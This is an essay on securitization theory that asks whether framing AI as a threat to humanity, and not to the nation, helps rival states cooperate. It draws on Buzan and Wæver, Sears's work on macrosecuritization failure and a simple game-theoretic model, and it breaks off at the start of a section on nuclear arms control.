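# Macrosecuritization and AI: does presenting AI as a threat to humanity, not to the nation, make cooperation easier?

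## What securitization theory means by a referent object

Securitization theory is an approach in international relations that studies how an issue comes to count as a matter of survival and what that status allows governments to do. It grew out of work in Copenhagen in the late 1980s. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, is the standard text of this "Copenhagen School". It defines *securitization* as the process through which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. The *referent object* is the party or thing that a speaker presents as facing the threat and having a claim to survive. It is usually a state, but it can also be a religion, a civilization or the whole of humanity.

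Buzan and Wæver later added the term *macrosecuritization* for securitization on a scale above the single state. The term is now also used in debates about artificial intelligence, where some speakers warn that a rival country's AI endangers the nation and others warn that AI endangers everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, found both kinds of claim in twenty-five American texts. The second kind reflects a hope that rival governments will find it easier to cooperate if they share a danger that threatens all of humanity. Securitization theory offers terms for examining that hope and some reasons to doubt it.

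### From a warning to an emergency

First, a *securitizing actor* presents an issue as an existential threat to a referent object and asks for *extraordinary measures*, meaning actions that ordinary political rules would not allow, such as suspending rights or governing in secret. The actor is usually someone with official authority, such as a minister, although scientists and campaigners also try this. *Securitisation Theory*, a student introduction from E-International Relations, describes how speakers usually stress urgency, warn of a point after which nothing else will matter, and offer a way out. This is only a *securitizing move*. According to the 1998 book, "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such".

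The sequence rests on an idea from the philosophy of language, the speech act, which is an utterance that does something as well as describing something. A promise, for example, creates an obligation. In the same way, a successful claim that something is a security issue changes what a government may do about it. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the theory and its applications, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka call the source of the danger the *referent subject*. A securitizing move therefore has to identify both who is in danger (the referent object) and from whom (the referent subject).

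The choice of referent object strongly affects which responses seem reasonable. Suppose someone uses an AI system to break into a laboratory's computer network and copies the design of an engineered pathogen. A defence minister tells parliament that a rival state's intelligence service was behind the theft and that the nation now faces a biological attack. The referent object is the nation, and the named enemy is the rival. The obvious remedies are then to expel the rival's scientists, classify the research, restrict exports of AI models and laboratory equipment, stockpile vaccines for the home population, and perhaps prepare to retaliate. Sharing the details of the break-in with the rival would seem absurd, because it would reveal what the defenders know.

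The head of an international health body might describe the same theft differently. Whoever copied the design can pass it on, and a pathogen built from it would spread through every country, including the thief's. In this account, the referent object is humanity. The danger comes from the pathogen, or from how easily anyone with AI assistance could obtain one, and no government has to be presented as the enemy. Common screening of synthetic DNA orders, early notice of break-ins and outbreaks, and inspection of laboratories everywhere are sensible remedies, and they need the rival's help. The secrecy that the minister favoured becomes part of the problem.

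The facts of the theft are identical in both accounts, but the word "humanity" does not produce the second list of remedies on its own. A speaker can name humanity as the party in danger and still name the rival as the source of the danger, on the ground that the rival's recklessness endangers everyone. That claim supports sanctions at least as well as it supports joint inspections. Whether a rival looks like a partner depends on both the party said to be in danger and the source of the danger, and probably more on the source.

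The last step, audience acceptance, is the least developed part of the theory. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite one critic who calls the founders' concept of the audience "radically underdeveloped", and Wæver himself has conceded that it needs a better definition. Scholars have not settled how to recognize acceptance. One proposed a change of policy as the sign, but policies change by degrees, so it is still unclear how much change counts as acceptance. There is also usually more than one audience. A claim may have to persuade the general public, a political elite, technical officials and scientists, and each group judges by different standards.

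One distinction from this debate matters a good deal for claims about humanity. An audience can give moral support, or it can give a formal mandate such as a vote in the legislature. The political scientist Paul Roe studied the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 and found the two coming apart: the prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win over public opinion but obtained the agreement of Parliament, and the invasion went ahead. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka speak of the "enabling audience", the one that actually empowers somebody to act. The defence minister in the theft case knows where to find it. The health official does not, because humanity has no legislature. The official's enabling audience is a set of governments, each of which answers to an audience at home, and a warning could win sympathy around the world without ever obtaining a mandate. (Nathan Sears, in a dissertation whose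 abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, gives the great powers the deciding role.)

### Why states last as referent objects

Speakers can try to make anything a referent object, but some candidates work much better than others. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) argue that the most durable are "limited collectivities", medium-sized groups such as states and nations. These groups can easily construct each other as threats. A state has neighbours of the same kind, often with armies, and its citizens already have a sense of "we" that depends partly on there being a "they". Securitizing actors struggle to find an audience when the referent object is an individual or all of humanity. One person's insecurity rarely moves a crowd, and humanity includes everybody, so there are no outsiders against whom its members could form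 a sense of "we".

The collectivity does not have to be a government. The 1998 book has a chapter on "societal security", which Dandrifosse, in *The Societal Sector*, summarizes as the security of communities that define themselves by a shared identity. Like states, these communities have a boundary.

Even a danger that crosses every boundary tends to be presented as a threat at this middle level. On 11 March 2020 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced a two-week lockdown against the coronavirus. *Translations of Security*, a 2022 book that Wæver co-wrote with Berling, Gad and others, recounts how the press conference presented the virus as a threat to Danish citizens, the healthcare system and the welfare state. Few recent events fit the description of a danger to all humankind better than a pandemic, yet the prime minister presented it as a danger to Denmark. This is only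 one speech, and a prime minister speaks to her own voters, but it illustrates Buzan and Wæver's point that the physical reach of a danger does not determine whose survival people will rally to protect.

### Claims larger than a state

Buzan and Wæver wrote the 2009 article because they thought the Copenhagen School had neglected the levels between the middle level and the world as a whole. Macrosecuritizations operate at those levels and can organize many smaller security issues under one larger threat. During the Cold War, a government fighting a local insurgency could present it as part of a worldwide struggle, and so obtain arms, money and justification that a purely local conflict would not have brought.

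The Cold War also shows that macrosecuritization need not concern humanity's survival, since each bloc defended a way of life against the other. In a short text in Berling and colleagues' book, Wæver and Buzan write that words like "freedom", "democracy" and "socialism" found audiences far beyond the United States and the Soviet Union, among ordinary people as well as elites, and that the resulting sense of threat was as deep as anything national security could produce. Both superpowers claimed to know what was best for humankind, so each experienced the other's existence as a threat to humankind's future. These grand claims made the conflict harder to contain.

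The same text sorts such universal claims by content into four kinds. An *inclusive* universalism is a belief about the best way for all people to live. The main examples are liberalism and Soviet communism, which are open in principle to anyone. An *exclusive* universalism claims superior rights or status for one group. Examples are the British and French empires, imperial Japan with its "Greater East-Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere", and Nazi racial doctrine. The third kind defends the existing international order against those who would overturn it. Wæver and Buzan put the war on terror here because it set nearly all the world's population, organized in sovereign states, against a small number of non-state terrorists. The fourth kind concerns a *physical threat* to all humankind, such as global warming, disease or an asteroid.

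Their main argument concerns how far each claim can spread. A claim that needs a human enemy limits itself, because the enemy will never accept it. Inclusive and exclusive universalisms also provoke opponents much like themselves, such as a rival ideology or a rival superpower. These universalisms become stable only by winning outright, as Rome, China and the Incas did within the worlds they knew, and nobody has managed that in modern times. A physical threat is separate from the people it threatens, so no group has to be left out and the claim could in principle reach the entire planet.

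Wæver and Buzan's point about physical threats is in tension with the argument about limited collectivities, though it does not contradict it. Without a human enemy, a claim can include everyone, but it also loses what makes national claims so gripping. Their point concerns how many people a claim could include, and we can infer little from it about how strongly any of them would respond. The theory does not determine which effect will be stronger in a given case, so the question needs historical and experimental evidence.

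What should count as a physical threat is also less clear than it looks. Unlike asteroids, pathogens and AI systems can be built by people, so a speaker can describe either one as a hazard to the species or as a weapon in a rival's hands. The stolen design could therefore fit two of the four categories, depending on the speaker.

### Constellations and the links inside them

Securitizations rarely occur in isolation. Buzan and Wæver use the term *security constellation* for the pattern of links between securitizations at different levels and by different actors. The idea appeared before their article, in the 1998 book, and they trace it through Copenhagen work of the 1980s to the sociologist Norbert Elias, who studied "figurations", webs of people who depend on one another.

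A link is *positive* when actors share a definition of the threat and *negative* when they define each other as the threat. During the Cold War, the United States and its European allies agreed about the Soviet danger, so the links within the Western bloc were positive and its members cooperated a great deal. The links between the blocs were negative, which did much to sustain the positive ones, since a common enemy gave the allies a reason to stay together. Cooperation did increase under this macrosecuritization, but only among the states included in the referent object.

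A shared outlook does not guarantee a positive link either. In a note to the 2009 article, Buzan and Wæver write that liberal democracies tend to recognize one another as their own kind, while fascist states see one another as different because each is devoted to its own nation. A communist state tends to regard itself as the only true representative of communism and the others as impostors. Two governments could likewise agree on humanity as the referent object, both declaring that AI-designed pathogens threaten it, and still have a negative link because each casts itself as humanity's responsible guardian and the other as the culprit.

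### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

The 1998 framework has two categories, emergency and normal politics, and much of what governments do about dangerous technologies fits neither. A licensing rule for laboratories, for example, is not an emergency measure, but it requires precautions with pathogens that ordinary goods don't require. The political scientist Olaf Corry argued in 2012 for a separate category of securitization that works through risk, and Mark Rhinard and colleagues developed a comparison of threat, risk and normal politics in 2024. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt that comparison for their study of AI. The last row of the table below applies it to the stolen design.

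| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something valued, which may not survive | Conditions that could lead to harm | An issue that government can measure and adjust |
| What the speaker wants | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance of costs and benefits |
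| What acceptance justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs against other goods |
| The stolen pathogen design | Identify the thief and strike back | Screen DNA orders and audit every laboratory's network | Weigh the cost of better network security against other research spending |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risks leads to more sustainable and cooperative responses than identifying threats. This is plausible, since a risk has causes that can be managed and often has no culprit to punish. However, they coded the language of texts, which cannot show that governments that talk about risk go on to cooperate more.

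The distinction between threat and risk is separate from the one between nation and humanity. A government can treat a rival's AI programme as either a threat or a risk, and it can do the same with a danger to the species. When appeals to humanity coincide with cooperation, the calmer language of risk may therefore explain some of the cooperation. Berling and colleagues point out that Buzan and Wæver's finding about limited collectivities covers only security in the strict sense, and that whether it holds for risk management is an open empirical question. Humanity might work well enough as a referent object for precaution even if it works poorly for emergency defence.

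The borders between the columns are still blurry. Engineers build safety margins into every bridge without anyone speaking of security. Some later theorists also drop the requirement of exceptional measures and require only a policy tailored to the supposed threat. Much routine regulation counts as securitization under their definition but not under the 1998 one.

### Why the founders preferred less security

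The founders of the Copenhagen School usually wanted less securitization. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's preferred long-range option was *desecuritization*, which means moving an issue out of emergency mode and back into ordinary political bargaining.

Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, traces the preference to the Cold War. Wæver, who described himself as a peace activist as well as a security expert, wanted dissidents in Eastern Europe to be able to change their societies without provoking a crackdown. He saw "security" as a label that a regime attaches to a development when it wants the right to use any means to stop it. Détente, the easing of tension between the blocs, offered a way to avoid the label. If Western governments and movements spoke of human rights and reassured Eastern leaders that their basic position was secure, reform at home would look less like an attack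 from abroad.

The objection to securitization applies beyond that history. An audience that accepts an emergency also accepts that officials may suspend rules and withhold information. Hansen observes that citizens may then lack the information that would make them want to withdraw their consent. This problem is acute in the theft case, because if the minister classifies the investigation, nobody outside government can check whether the rival state committed the theft.

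Wæver thought desecuritization was sometimes wrong, because some prospects are bad enough that a responsible person should securitize them to block the worst. His example is European integration, which treats a return to Europe's past wars as the danger. Such a return would threaten everyone in Europe, and fear of it has helped keep many smaller quarrels from becoming security disputes between neighbours. The example is encouraging for the idea of humanity as a referent object, because no living government has to be the enemy. But Europeans had fought those wars within living memory, and people have no such experience of an unprecedented danger.

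Moving an issue out of security can also go badly. Hansen distinguishes several outcomes in the research. The conflict may be resolved and the issue returned to open debate. It may only recede, as the Cold War did under détente, while the rivalry continues in the background. Sometimes the issue drops out of public discussion, along with people who are still in danger. Or a new threat may replace the old one. The theorist Andreas Behnke argues that such replacement is unavoidable because he agrees with the German jurist Carl Schmitt that a political community cannot exist without an enemy. If Behnke is right, the prospects for humanity securitization are poor, because rivals might unite against a pathogen for a while but would soon look for human enemies again. Hansen treats Behnke's position as a basic view of what politics is, which no set of cases could refute. Evidence could test the narrower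 claim that shared threats lose their influence once the immediate danger fades.

Other scholars dispute the founders' preference itself. *Progressive and regressive securitisation* acknowledges that most of the literature focuses on the harm to democratic debate, but notes that securitization can also put neglected issues on the political agenda. *Transformative securitization* compares Danish and Norwegian responses to Covid-19, the Russian invasion of Ukraine and climate change. Some of these responses strengthened the executive and narrowed debate, as the founders would have expected. Others, especially on climate, involved citizens and aimed at long-term reform.

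The founders' worry also applies to threats to humanity. Just as a national emergency can let a government override its citizens, a planetary one might let powerful governments override weaker ones. The subtitle of *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) raises this suspicion by asking whether the idea means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". States could truly cooperate under such a claim, but on terms that a few of them set for everyone else.

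### Constructed threats and real ones

Securitization theorists hold that an issue becomes a security issue through an exchange between an actor and an audience, whereas traditional realists in international relations trace insecurity to facts about the world, chiefly military ones. In the stock example, Iraq, President George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held usable weapons of mass destruction, and the war followed. The securitization succeeded even though investigators later found no stockpile of such weapons.

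A real danger can also exist without being treated as an emergency. Kivalina, a village of around 400 Inuit on the Alaskan coast, is losing its land to storms because the sea ice that once protected it has melted. Its residents voted in 1992 to move. The anthropologist Frank Sejersen writes in Berling and colleagues' book that the villagers regard the erosion as a matter of security for their community, while the authorities have treated it largely as an engineering problem and supplied sandbags and stone walls. Relocating the village could cost 100 million dollars, and whether the erosion is called a security problem affects whether anyone pays for the move.

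Scholars dispute how far the founders went. The 1998 book describes its view of security as constructivist "all the way down", meaning that nothing is a security issue until people make it one. Floyd (2018) points out in *Collective securitisation in the EU* that the founders nevertheless set limits on what security is and who can perform a securitization. Hansen reads Wæver as saying that whether to securitize is a political choice, which no objective measure of a threat can settle. One can accept that and still believe that some dangers would kill people even if nobody securitized them.

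Writers on human survival have to accept the second belief. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that governments that neglect humanity's survival in their nuclear policy will cause a catastrophe, which would also defeat the purpose of national security. Sears's phrase "macrosecuritization failure" also implies that the danger was real, or at least that the warning was credible, because otherwise governments would not have failed at anything. A strict constructivist could record that governments did not respond to a warning, but would have no basis for calling this an error. In the case of the stolen design, virologists can say whether the pathogen would work and how fast it would spread. Their answer would give either speaker better grounds for alarm, but it would not determine whether an audience should think of itself as a nation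 under attack or as a species at risk.

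## How naming humanity as the endangered party could lead to cooperation

The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that whether governments cooperate against a danger depends largely on whether they see it as a threat to the nation or to the species. He made the argument in *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, a doctoral dissertation he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023). His explanation of why a common danger sometimes brings rivals together, but more often does not, is specific enough to test.

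### Existential security

An earlier article, Sears's *Existential security* (2020), laid the groundwork by proposing the survival of humankind as the central aim of security policy. Sears was concerned with *anthropogenic existential threats*, human-made dangers that could bring down civilization or, at worst, kill everyone. These include nuclear war and engineered pandemics, but not asteroids.

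Policymakers already had two frameworks. National security protects the state, and "human security" protects individual people. Sears found serious limitations in both, and he thought the national framework could make existential threats worse. For example, a government that fears nuclear war may build more warheads to deter its rival, which makes any war between them more destructive. His alternative, *existential security*, keeps the usual structure of a security claim but replaces the state with humankind as the party to be protected.

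Hobson and Corry doubt that the structure transfers so easily. The practices that go with it, such as suspending ordinary rules in an emergency, developed around sovereign states, and particularly around the "national security" institutions that replaced ministries of war from about 1940. Applying those practices to the whole planet may also bring in the assumption that something like a global state should carry them out. Hobson and Corry also ask whether national security is really obsolete in the face of such dangers, "or do we only wish it to be so".

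*Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes Sears's own doubts from a conversation in 2020. He asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his work had glossed over differences between communities in order to create a single humanity. This matters for cooperation as well as for fairness, because a government that suspects "humanity" means its rival's interests will not regard the danger as shared, even if the speaker is sincere.

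### The argument of the dissertation

No political body has both the authority and the means to speak and act for humanity. The health official faced this problem in the case of the stolen pathogen design, and Sears's argument starts from it. Lewis-Jones, in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, partly blames this gap for the failure to treat nuclear war as a threat to the species, and suggests that a world government with a monopoly of nuclear force may be morally obligatory. Sears looked for an explanation that would work without a world government.

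In such a world, Sears argued, the great powers decide. In a separate paper, which Belfield describes, he counted as great powers only the states with the material capacity to destroy humanity, which he identified as the United States, Russia and China. On this definition, the governments that must accept a warning are the ones whose weapons, emissions or machines it concerns, so they have the most to give up.

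Smaller states can still achieve something. Lewis-Jones points to Mexico's part in the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. But the treaty didn't remove any warheads from a great power's arsenal, so the example qualifies Sears's premise without overturning it.

The great powers then face two competing security narratives, much like the minister's and the health official's accounts of the stolen design. In the national narrative, the remedy is military strength, deterrence or a lead in the new technology, while in the humanity narrative it is mutual restraint, with some limits on what each state may do within its own borders. A government can use both, even in one speech, but they support different policies.

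Sears concluded that when the humanity narrative prevails, it "can open space for great power consensus", but when the national narrative prevails, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat" and states put their own power first. The cautious phrase "can open space" suggests that the humanity narrative helps states agree, and may be necessary for agreement, but does not guarantee it.

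Sears named three variables that influence which narrative wins:

- **The stability of the distribution of power.** If the ranking of the great powers looks settled, a government risks less by holding back. If a rival is catching up, restraint may look like handing over the lead.
- **Domestic securitizing actors.** Scientists, generals, officials and companies compete to persuade the state, and they differ in their interests and in their access to the people who decide.
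- **Leaders' beliefs and perceptions.** A president or general secretary has to judge how serious the shared danger is and how dangerous the rival is.

He called the unsuccessful outcome *macrosecuritization failure*. It occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states do not respond on a scale "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". A warning therefore doesn't count if the speaker lacks such a claim or offers no remedy. Partial responses are harder to classify. Almost all arms treaties reduce a danger somewhat without neutralizing it, so an analyst who requires neutralization will find many more failures than one who accepts reduction.

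### Ten episodes

Sears examined ten attempts to present something as a threat to all humanity. He coded four as at least partial successes and six as failures.

| Episode | What the warning concerned | Sears's coding |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | A common authority over the new technology | Failure |
| Nuclear proliferation | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | Success, at least in part |
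| Biological weapons | Disease as a weapon of war | Success, at least in part |
| Ozone hole | Damage to the layer that screens out ultraviolet light | Success, at least in part |
| Nuclear winter | Global cooling caused by smoke from burning cities | Success, at least in part |
| Global warming | Rising temperatures from greenhouse gases | Failure |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Outlawing the weapons for every state | Failure |
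| Artificial intelligence | Advanced systems that could endanger everyone | Failure |
| Climate emergency | Calls for emergency action on climate change | Failure |
| Biodiversity loss | The disappearance of other species | Failure |

The dissertation studies three of these closely: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onward.

The list itself offers some support for Sears's argument. Four of the ten episodes concern nuclear weapons, and two of these succeeded while two failed. The destructive power of nuclear weapons therefore cannot by itself explain when governments agree about them. Something else must have differed between the episodes, and the dominant narrative is a reasonable candidate.

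The warnings also differed in what they required of the great powers. An agreement against proliferation mainly binds other countries to do without the bomb, whereas under prohibition the great powers would have to give up their own. A great power that cared only about its own position might therefore welcome a non-proliferation agreement and reject prohibition without considering humanity at all.

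### An illustrative game

A small game helps show what a change of narrative could do. The numbers are invented and do not come from Sears or any historical case.

Two states each decide whether to race for a dangerous technology or to restrain themselves. If only one races, it gains 30 in power and wealth and the other loses 30. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Racing can also cause a catastrophe in which each state loses 100. The chance of catastrophe is zero if neither races, 20% if one does and 30% if both do.

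A sole racer that counts only its own losses therefore expects 30 minus 20% of 100, which is 10. If it also counts the rival's loss from a catastrophe, it subtracts 20% of 200 and expects −10. The table shows one state's expected payoff in each situation.

| This state | Its rival | Chance of catastrophe | Counting its own losses only | Counting both states' catastrophe losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
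| Restrains | Restrains | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Restrains | 20% | 10 | −10 |
| Races | Races | 30% | −30 | −60 |
| Restrains | Races | 20% | −50 | −70 |

A state that counts only its own losses will race whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the state gets 10 by racing and 0 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets −30 by racing and −50 by holding back. Both states reason this way and end up at −30, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both states already understand the danger, so more information about the payoffs would not help.

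If both governments accept humanity as the referent object, with their two populations standing in for humanity, each adds the other's catastrophe loss to its own but still cares about its position in the rivalry. Restraint is now better than racing if the rival also shows restraint (0 against −10), but racing is still better if the rival races (−60 against −70). In that second case, falling behind means a loss of 30, while holding back lowers the joint expected loss by only 20.

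Each state's choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. If a state thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *q*, restraint has an expected value of −70(1 − *q*) and racing has an expected value of −10*q* − 60(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* is one half, so each state shows restraint only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

Framing AI as a threat to humanity makes possible an agreement that self-interest alone would have ruled out, but it does not bring that agreement about. Two governments that sincerely fear for humanity can still race if each distrusts the other. This is closer to Sears's cautious phrase about opening space for consensus than to the popular idea that a common danger unites people.

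Presenting AI as a threat to humanity does not make cooperation easier if it persuades only one state. The other state will race regardless, and the persuaded state will race too if it understands this. Speeches from one country therefore provide little evidence about the prospects for cooperation, and researchers need to know how other great powers talk about the danger and interpret each other's statements. The book *Chinese Macrosecuritization* is useful here because it examines how security language about humanity, civilization and nature has affected China's domestic and international politics.

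The result would change if a government's idea of humanity included people in other countries. If it counted more than 200 in losses from the catastrophe outside its own borders, it would restrain itself even against a racer, because the extra ten percentage points of risk would matter more to it than falling behind. Its own people would do worse, at −50 instead of −30. The government might find that hard to defend at home, especially if the rival seemed ungrateful.

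### Belief and interest can do the same work

States that count only their own losses face the payoffs in the last column of the table if they believe that the chance of catastrophe is 40% with one racer and 60% with two. A sole racer then expects 30 minus 40, or −10, and its rival expects −30 minus 40, or −70. If both race, each expects −60.

A government's expected loss is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the losses it counts, so counting twice the losses has the same effect as believing the chance is twice as high. If two states moved from racing to restraint, an outside observer could not tell from their behaviour whether they had begun to care about each other's people or had only become more frightened for their own.

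A change in interests would have the same effect. If the chances stay at 20% and 30%, each state counts only its own losses, and the prize falls from 30 to 15, the payoffs become −5 for a sole racer, −35 for its rival and −30 for each of two racers. These are half the figures in the last column, so the states face the same choice, with the same 50% threshold. Conversely, if alarm about the rival doubled the prize from 30 to 60, a state that counted both countries' catastrophe losses would expect 20 from racing alone and would be back in the prisoner's dilemma.

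That last case may be close to what Sears meant by fear of the Other. Lewis-Jones describes something similar in nuclear deterrence. Drawing on work in group psychology, he distinguishes symbolic threats to a group's standing or institutions from physical threats of annihilation, and he argues that supporters of deterrence confuse the two. In the game, a government that made this mistake would treat the loss of 30 as the loss of 100. No appeal to humanity could easily outweigh that, and correcting the mistake might do more good than changing the referent object.

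All three of Sears's variables can affect the game without changing who is said to be in danger. A shift in the distribution of power changes the prize, domestic actors can exaggerate the prize or play down the risk, and leaders' beliefs determine the probabilities. Sears treated these variables as conditions that help one narrative prevail over the other, but each could also lead directly to cooperation or rivalry, and the narrative might simply follow from that outcome.

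The early history of the atomic bomb suggests that cooperation depends largely on whether leaders believe in the danger. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* on how dangerous technologies become permanent, builds on Sears but starts with disagreement about the danger itself. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, describes President Harry Truman as only half persuaded that atomic weapons were an existential threat and says Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. If that is right, the two leaders never shared a fear that the national narrative had to overcome.

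The same work describes how interests can become entrenched while people still disagree about how dangerous a new technology is. By the time they agree, they have built institutions and strategies around it that make it hard to give up. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. A government in that position could fully accept the humanity narrative and still keep its weapons, because they had become harder to give up in the meantime.

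### Where the referent object matters most

In the game, the belief that racing will cause a catastrophe can stop a state that doesn't care about others, but only because the catastrophe hurts both states badly. Suppose instead that a catastrophe would lower the racing state's payoff by only 20 and that the rest of the damage would fall on other people. The state would still gain 10 overall by racing, even if it were certain that racing would cause the catastrophe. It would stop only if it cared about the people harmed.

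*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* describes nuclear deterrence in much this way. If deterrence does make major wars less frequent, people alive today receive most of the benefit. They pass much of the expected harm on to other countries, other species and future generations. A government could understand the long-run risk and still consider deterrence worth the risk for its own citizens, and every later government could make the same calculation until a war came. For a danger like this, the policy could depend on whose survival counts.

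Advocates of existential security often use a different argument, that a state should protect humanity because its own survival is at stake. Belfield ends his tribute with the lesson that "national survival requires humanity's survival" and a call to persuade the great powers that the risks are real. This appeal to belief and self-interest may well be the best way to approach a government, but its success would not show that changing the referent object had made the difference.

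Fear for one's own survival can also fail to produce action. The same summary cites surveys from the Cold War and from recent years in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986, Howard Schuman and colleagues reported two explanations: respondents placed nuclear war in the distant future, and they felt they could do nothing about it. Neither attitude depends much on whether the threat is national or global. A warning that humanity is in danger would probably meet the same response if it offered no practical remedy.

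### Does the frame produce agreement or record it?

Sears's claim requires the humanity narrative to come before cooperation and help bring it about. The order could easily be the reverse. Governments that have already found an agreement in their interest have good reasons to announce it in humanity's name, since this flatters both sides and lets each make concessions without seeming to yield to the other. A historian who read only the treaty and the speeches at the signing would then find the humanity narrative at its height just when the states were cooperating, even though the narrative was a result of their consensus.

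Deciding which narrative "prevailed" also risks circular reasoning. Scholars have no settled test for audience acceptance, so some treat a change of policy as evidence of it. If an analyst infers from the great powers' agreement that the humanity narrative prevailed, and then uses that to explain the agreement, the explanation adds nothing. Sears's theory needs a way to measure which narrative dominated without knowing how the negotiations ended.

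Leaders' private papers could help show whether naming humanity as the endangered party leads to cooperation. Suppose officials in two rival governments began to write about a danger to everyone in documents they never expected outsiders to read, and did so before their estimates of the risk or their military prospects had changed. If they then gave up something valuable, the choice of humanity as the referent object would be a good explanation. If they wrote mostly about protecting their own cities, or about the consequences of a race they might lose, their public appeals to humanity would look more like presentation. Researchers can also run experiments that assign messages at random, which solves the problem of timing, but the participants rarely make decisions about weapons.

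The frame might also work by changing governments' expectations of each other, which were so important in the game. If both governments publicly commit themselves to protecting humanity, each may put the chance of the other's restraint above one half. But every government in the game benefits from its rival's restraint, whatever it intends to do itself, so a state secretly planning to race has just as much reason to make this commitment. Governments would therefore need to back their commitments with something that a state planning to race would not want to offer, such as inspections. It would then be hard to say how much of the resulting cooperation was due to the commitments themselves.

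### What ten cases can establish

Ten episodes are few for a theory with three variables. Even if each variable took only two values, they would form eight combinations, with little more than one episode for each on average. The episodes are also not independent. Four concern nuclear weapons, two concern climate change, and the same few governments appear repeatedly. What those governments learned or resented in one negotiation probably affected the next.

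The coding is also open to dispute. Belfield asks whether the ban on biological weapons should count as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. If they are right, nuclear proliferation and nuclear winter would count as failures on Sears's list. Accepting both objections would leave one success in ten cases, the ozone hole. The disagreement may partly reflect different standards, since a limited agreement on proliferation can achieve its aims while the weapons remain.

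Whether a response was "sufficient" also depends on what happened afterwards, including things the negotiators could not have known. A treaty may look sufficient when governments sign it and inadequate once someone discovers a secret programme. For rare catastrophes, useful evidence may never appear. Decades without a nuclear war could reflect a good response, or a bad response and luck, and Lewis-Jones observes that failure to protect humanity from nuclear war would become apparent only after the war. AI presents the opposite difficulty, because Sears coded it as a failure while the episode was still under way.

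Sears deserves credit for studying failures at all. *Failed Securitization* (Ruzicka 2019) shows that researchers had concentrated almost entirely on securitizing moves that worked. The preference goes back to the 1998 book, whose stated interest was mainly in successful instances. Ruzicka objects, following the political scientist Barbara Geddes, that a researcher who selects cases by their outcome cannot support a causal claim, since the same causes may have been present in cases where nothing happened. If studies of emergency language examine only emergencies that people accepted, the language will always seem powerful.

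Ruzicka suggests four reasons why a securitizing move may fail. The speaker may not know how to make a convincing security claim in that setting. An accusation of witchcraft in Salem, for example, would be received very differently today than in the seventeenth century. The speaker may lack authority with the audience. The supposed threat may be hard to securitize, as when President Obama called for abolishing nuclear weapons while also overseeing a massive upgrade of the American arsenal. Finally, the audience may reject the claim, as many Liberians did in 2014 when they assumed their government was lying about Ebola.

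Only the Obama example points clearly towards a competing idea of national security. The others show that a warning can fail even when no foreign rival is involved, and some of Sears's six failures may have similar causes. Rivalry is an obvious possible cause of the failure on atomic energy, but a less obvious reason for neglecting biodiversity, because a country gains little military advantage by letting species disappear. Uchaev and Kvartalnov criticise existing explanations of these failures as disparate and ad hoc. A single explanation based on rivalry would be simpler, but that is an advantage only if it fits all six cases.

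Sears's list also lacks a comparison group, because every episode on it involves a serious attempt to present a danger as a threat to humanity. To learn what such attempts contribute, we would need to know how often rivals cooperated when they faced a common danger and nobody presented it as a threat to humanity. Belfield mentions a possible addition to the list, the international control of anti-ballistic missiles (weapons designed to shoot down incoming warheads), which he calls an excellent example of great-power consensus. If the negotiators acted out of fear for humanity, it would be another success for Sears's theory. But if each side only wanted to avoid an expensive race that would leave it no safer, it would show that great powers can limit a dangerous technology for ordinary national reasons.

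## Nuclear weapons: failed control in 1946 and partial agreement in 1985–1987

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to put atomic energy under international control and failed. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. Leaders appealed to the survival of humanity both times. Sears counted the first attempt as a failure and the warnings about nuclear winter shortly before the treaty as at least a partial success.

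The comparison keeps the weapon and the rivals the same, which rules out some explanations. It does not isolate the effect of the language, because much else had changed by 1987, most importantly that both sides now had nuclear weapons.

### The scientists' warnings

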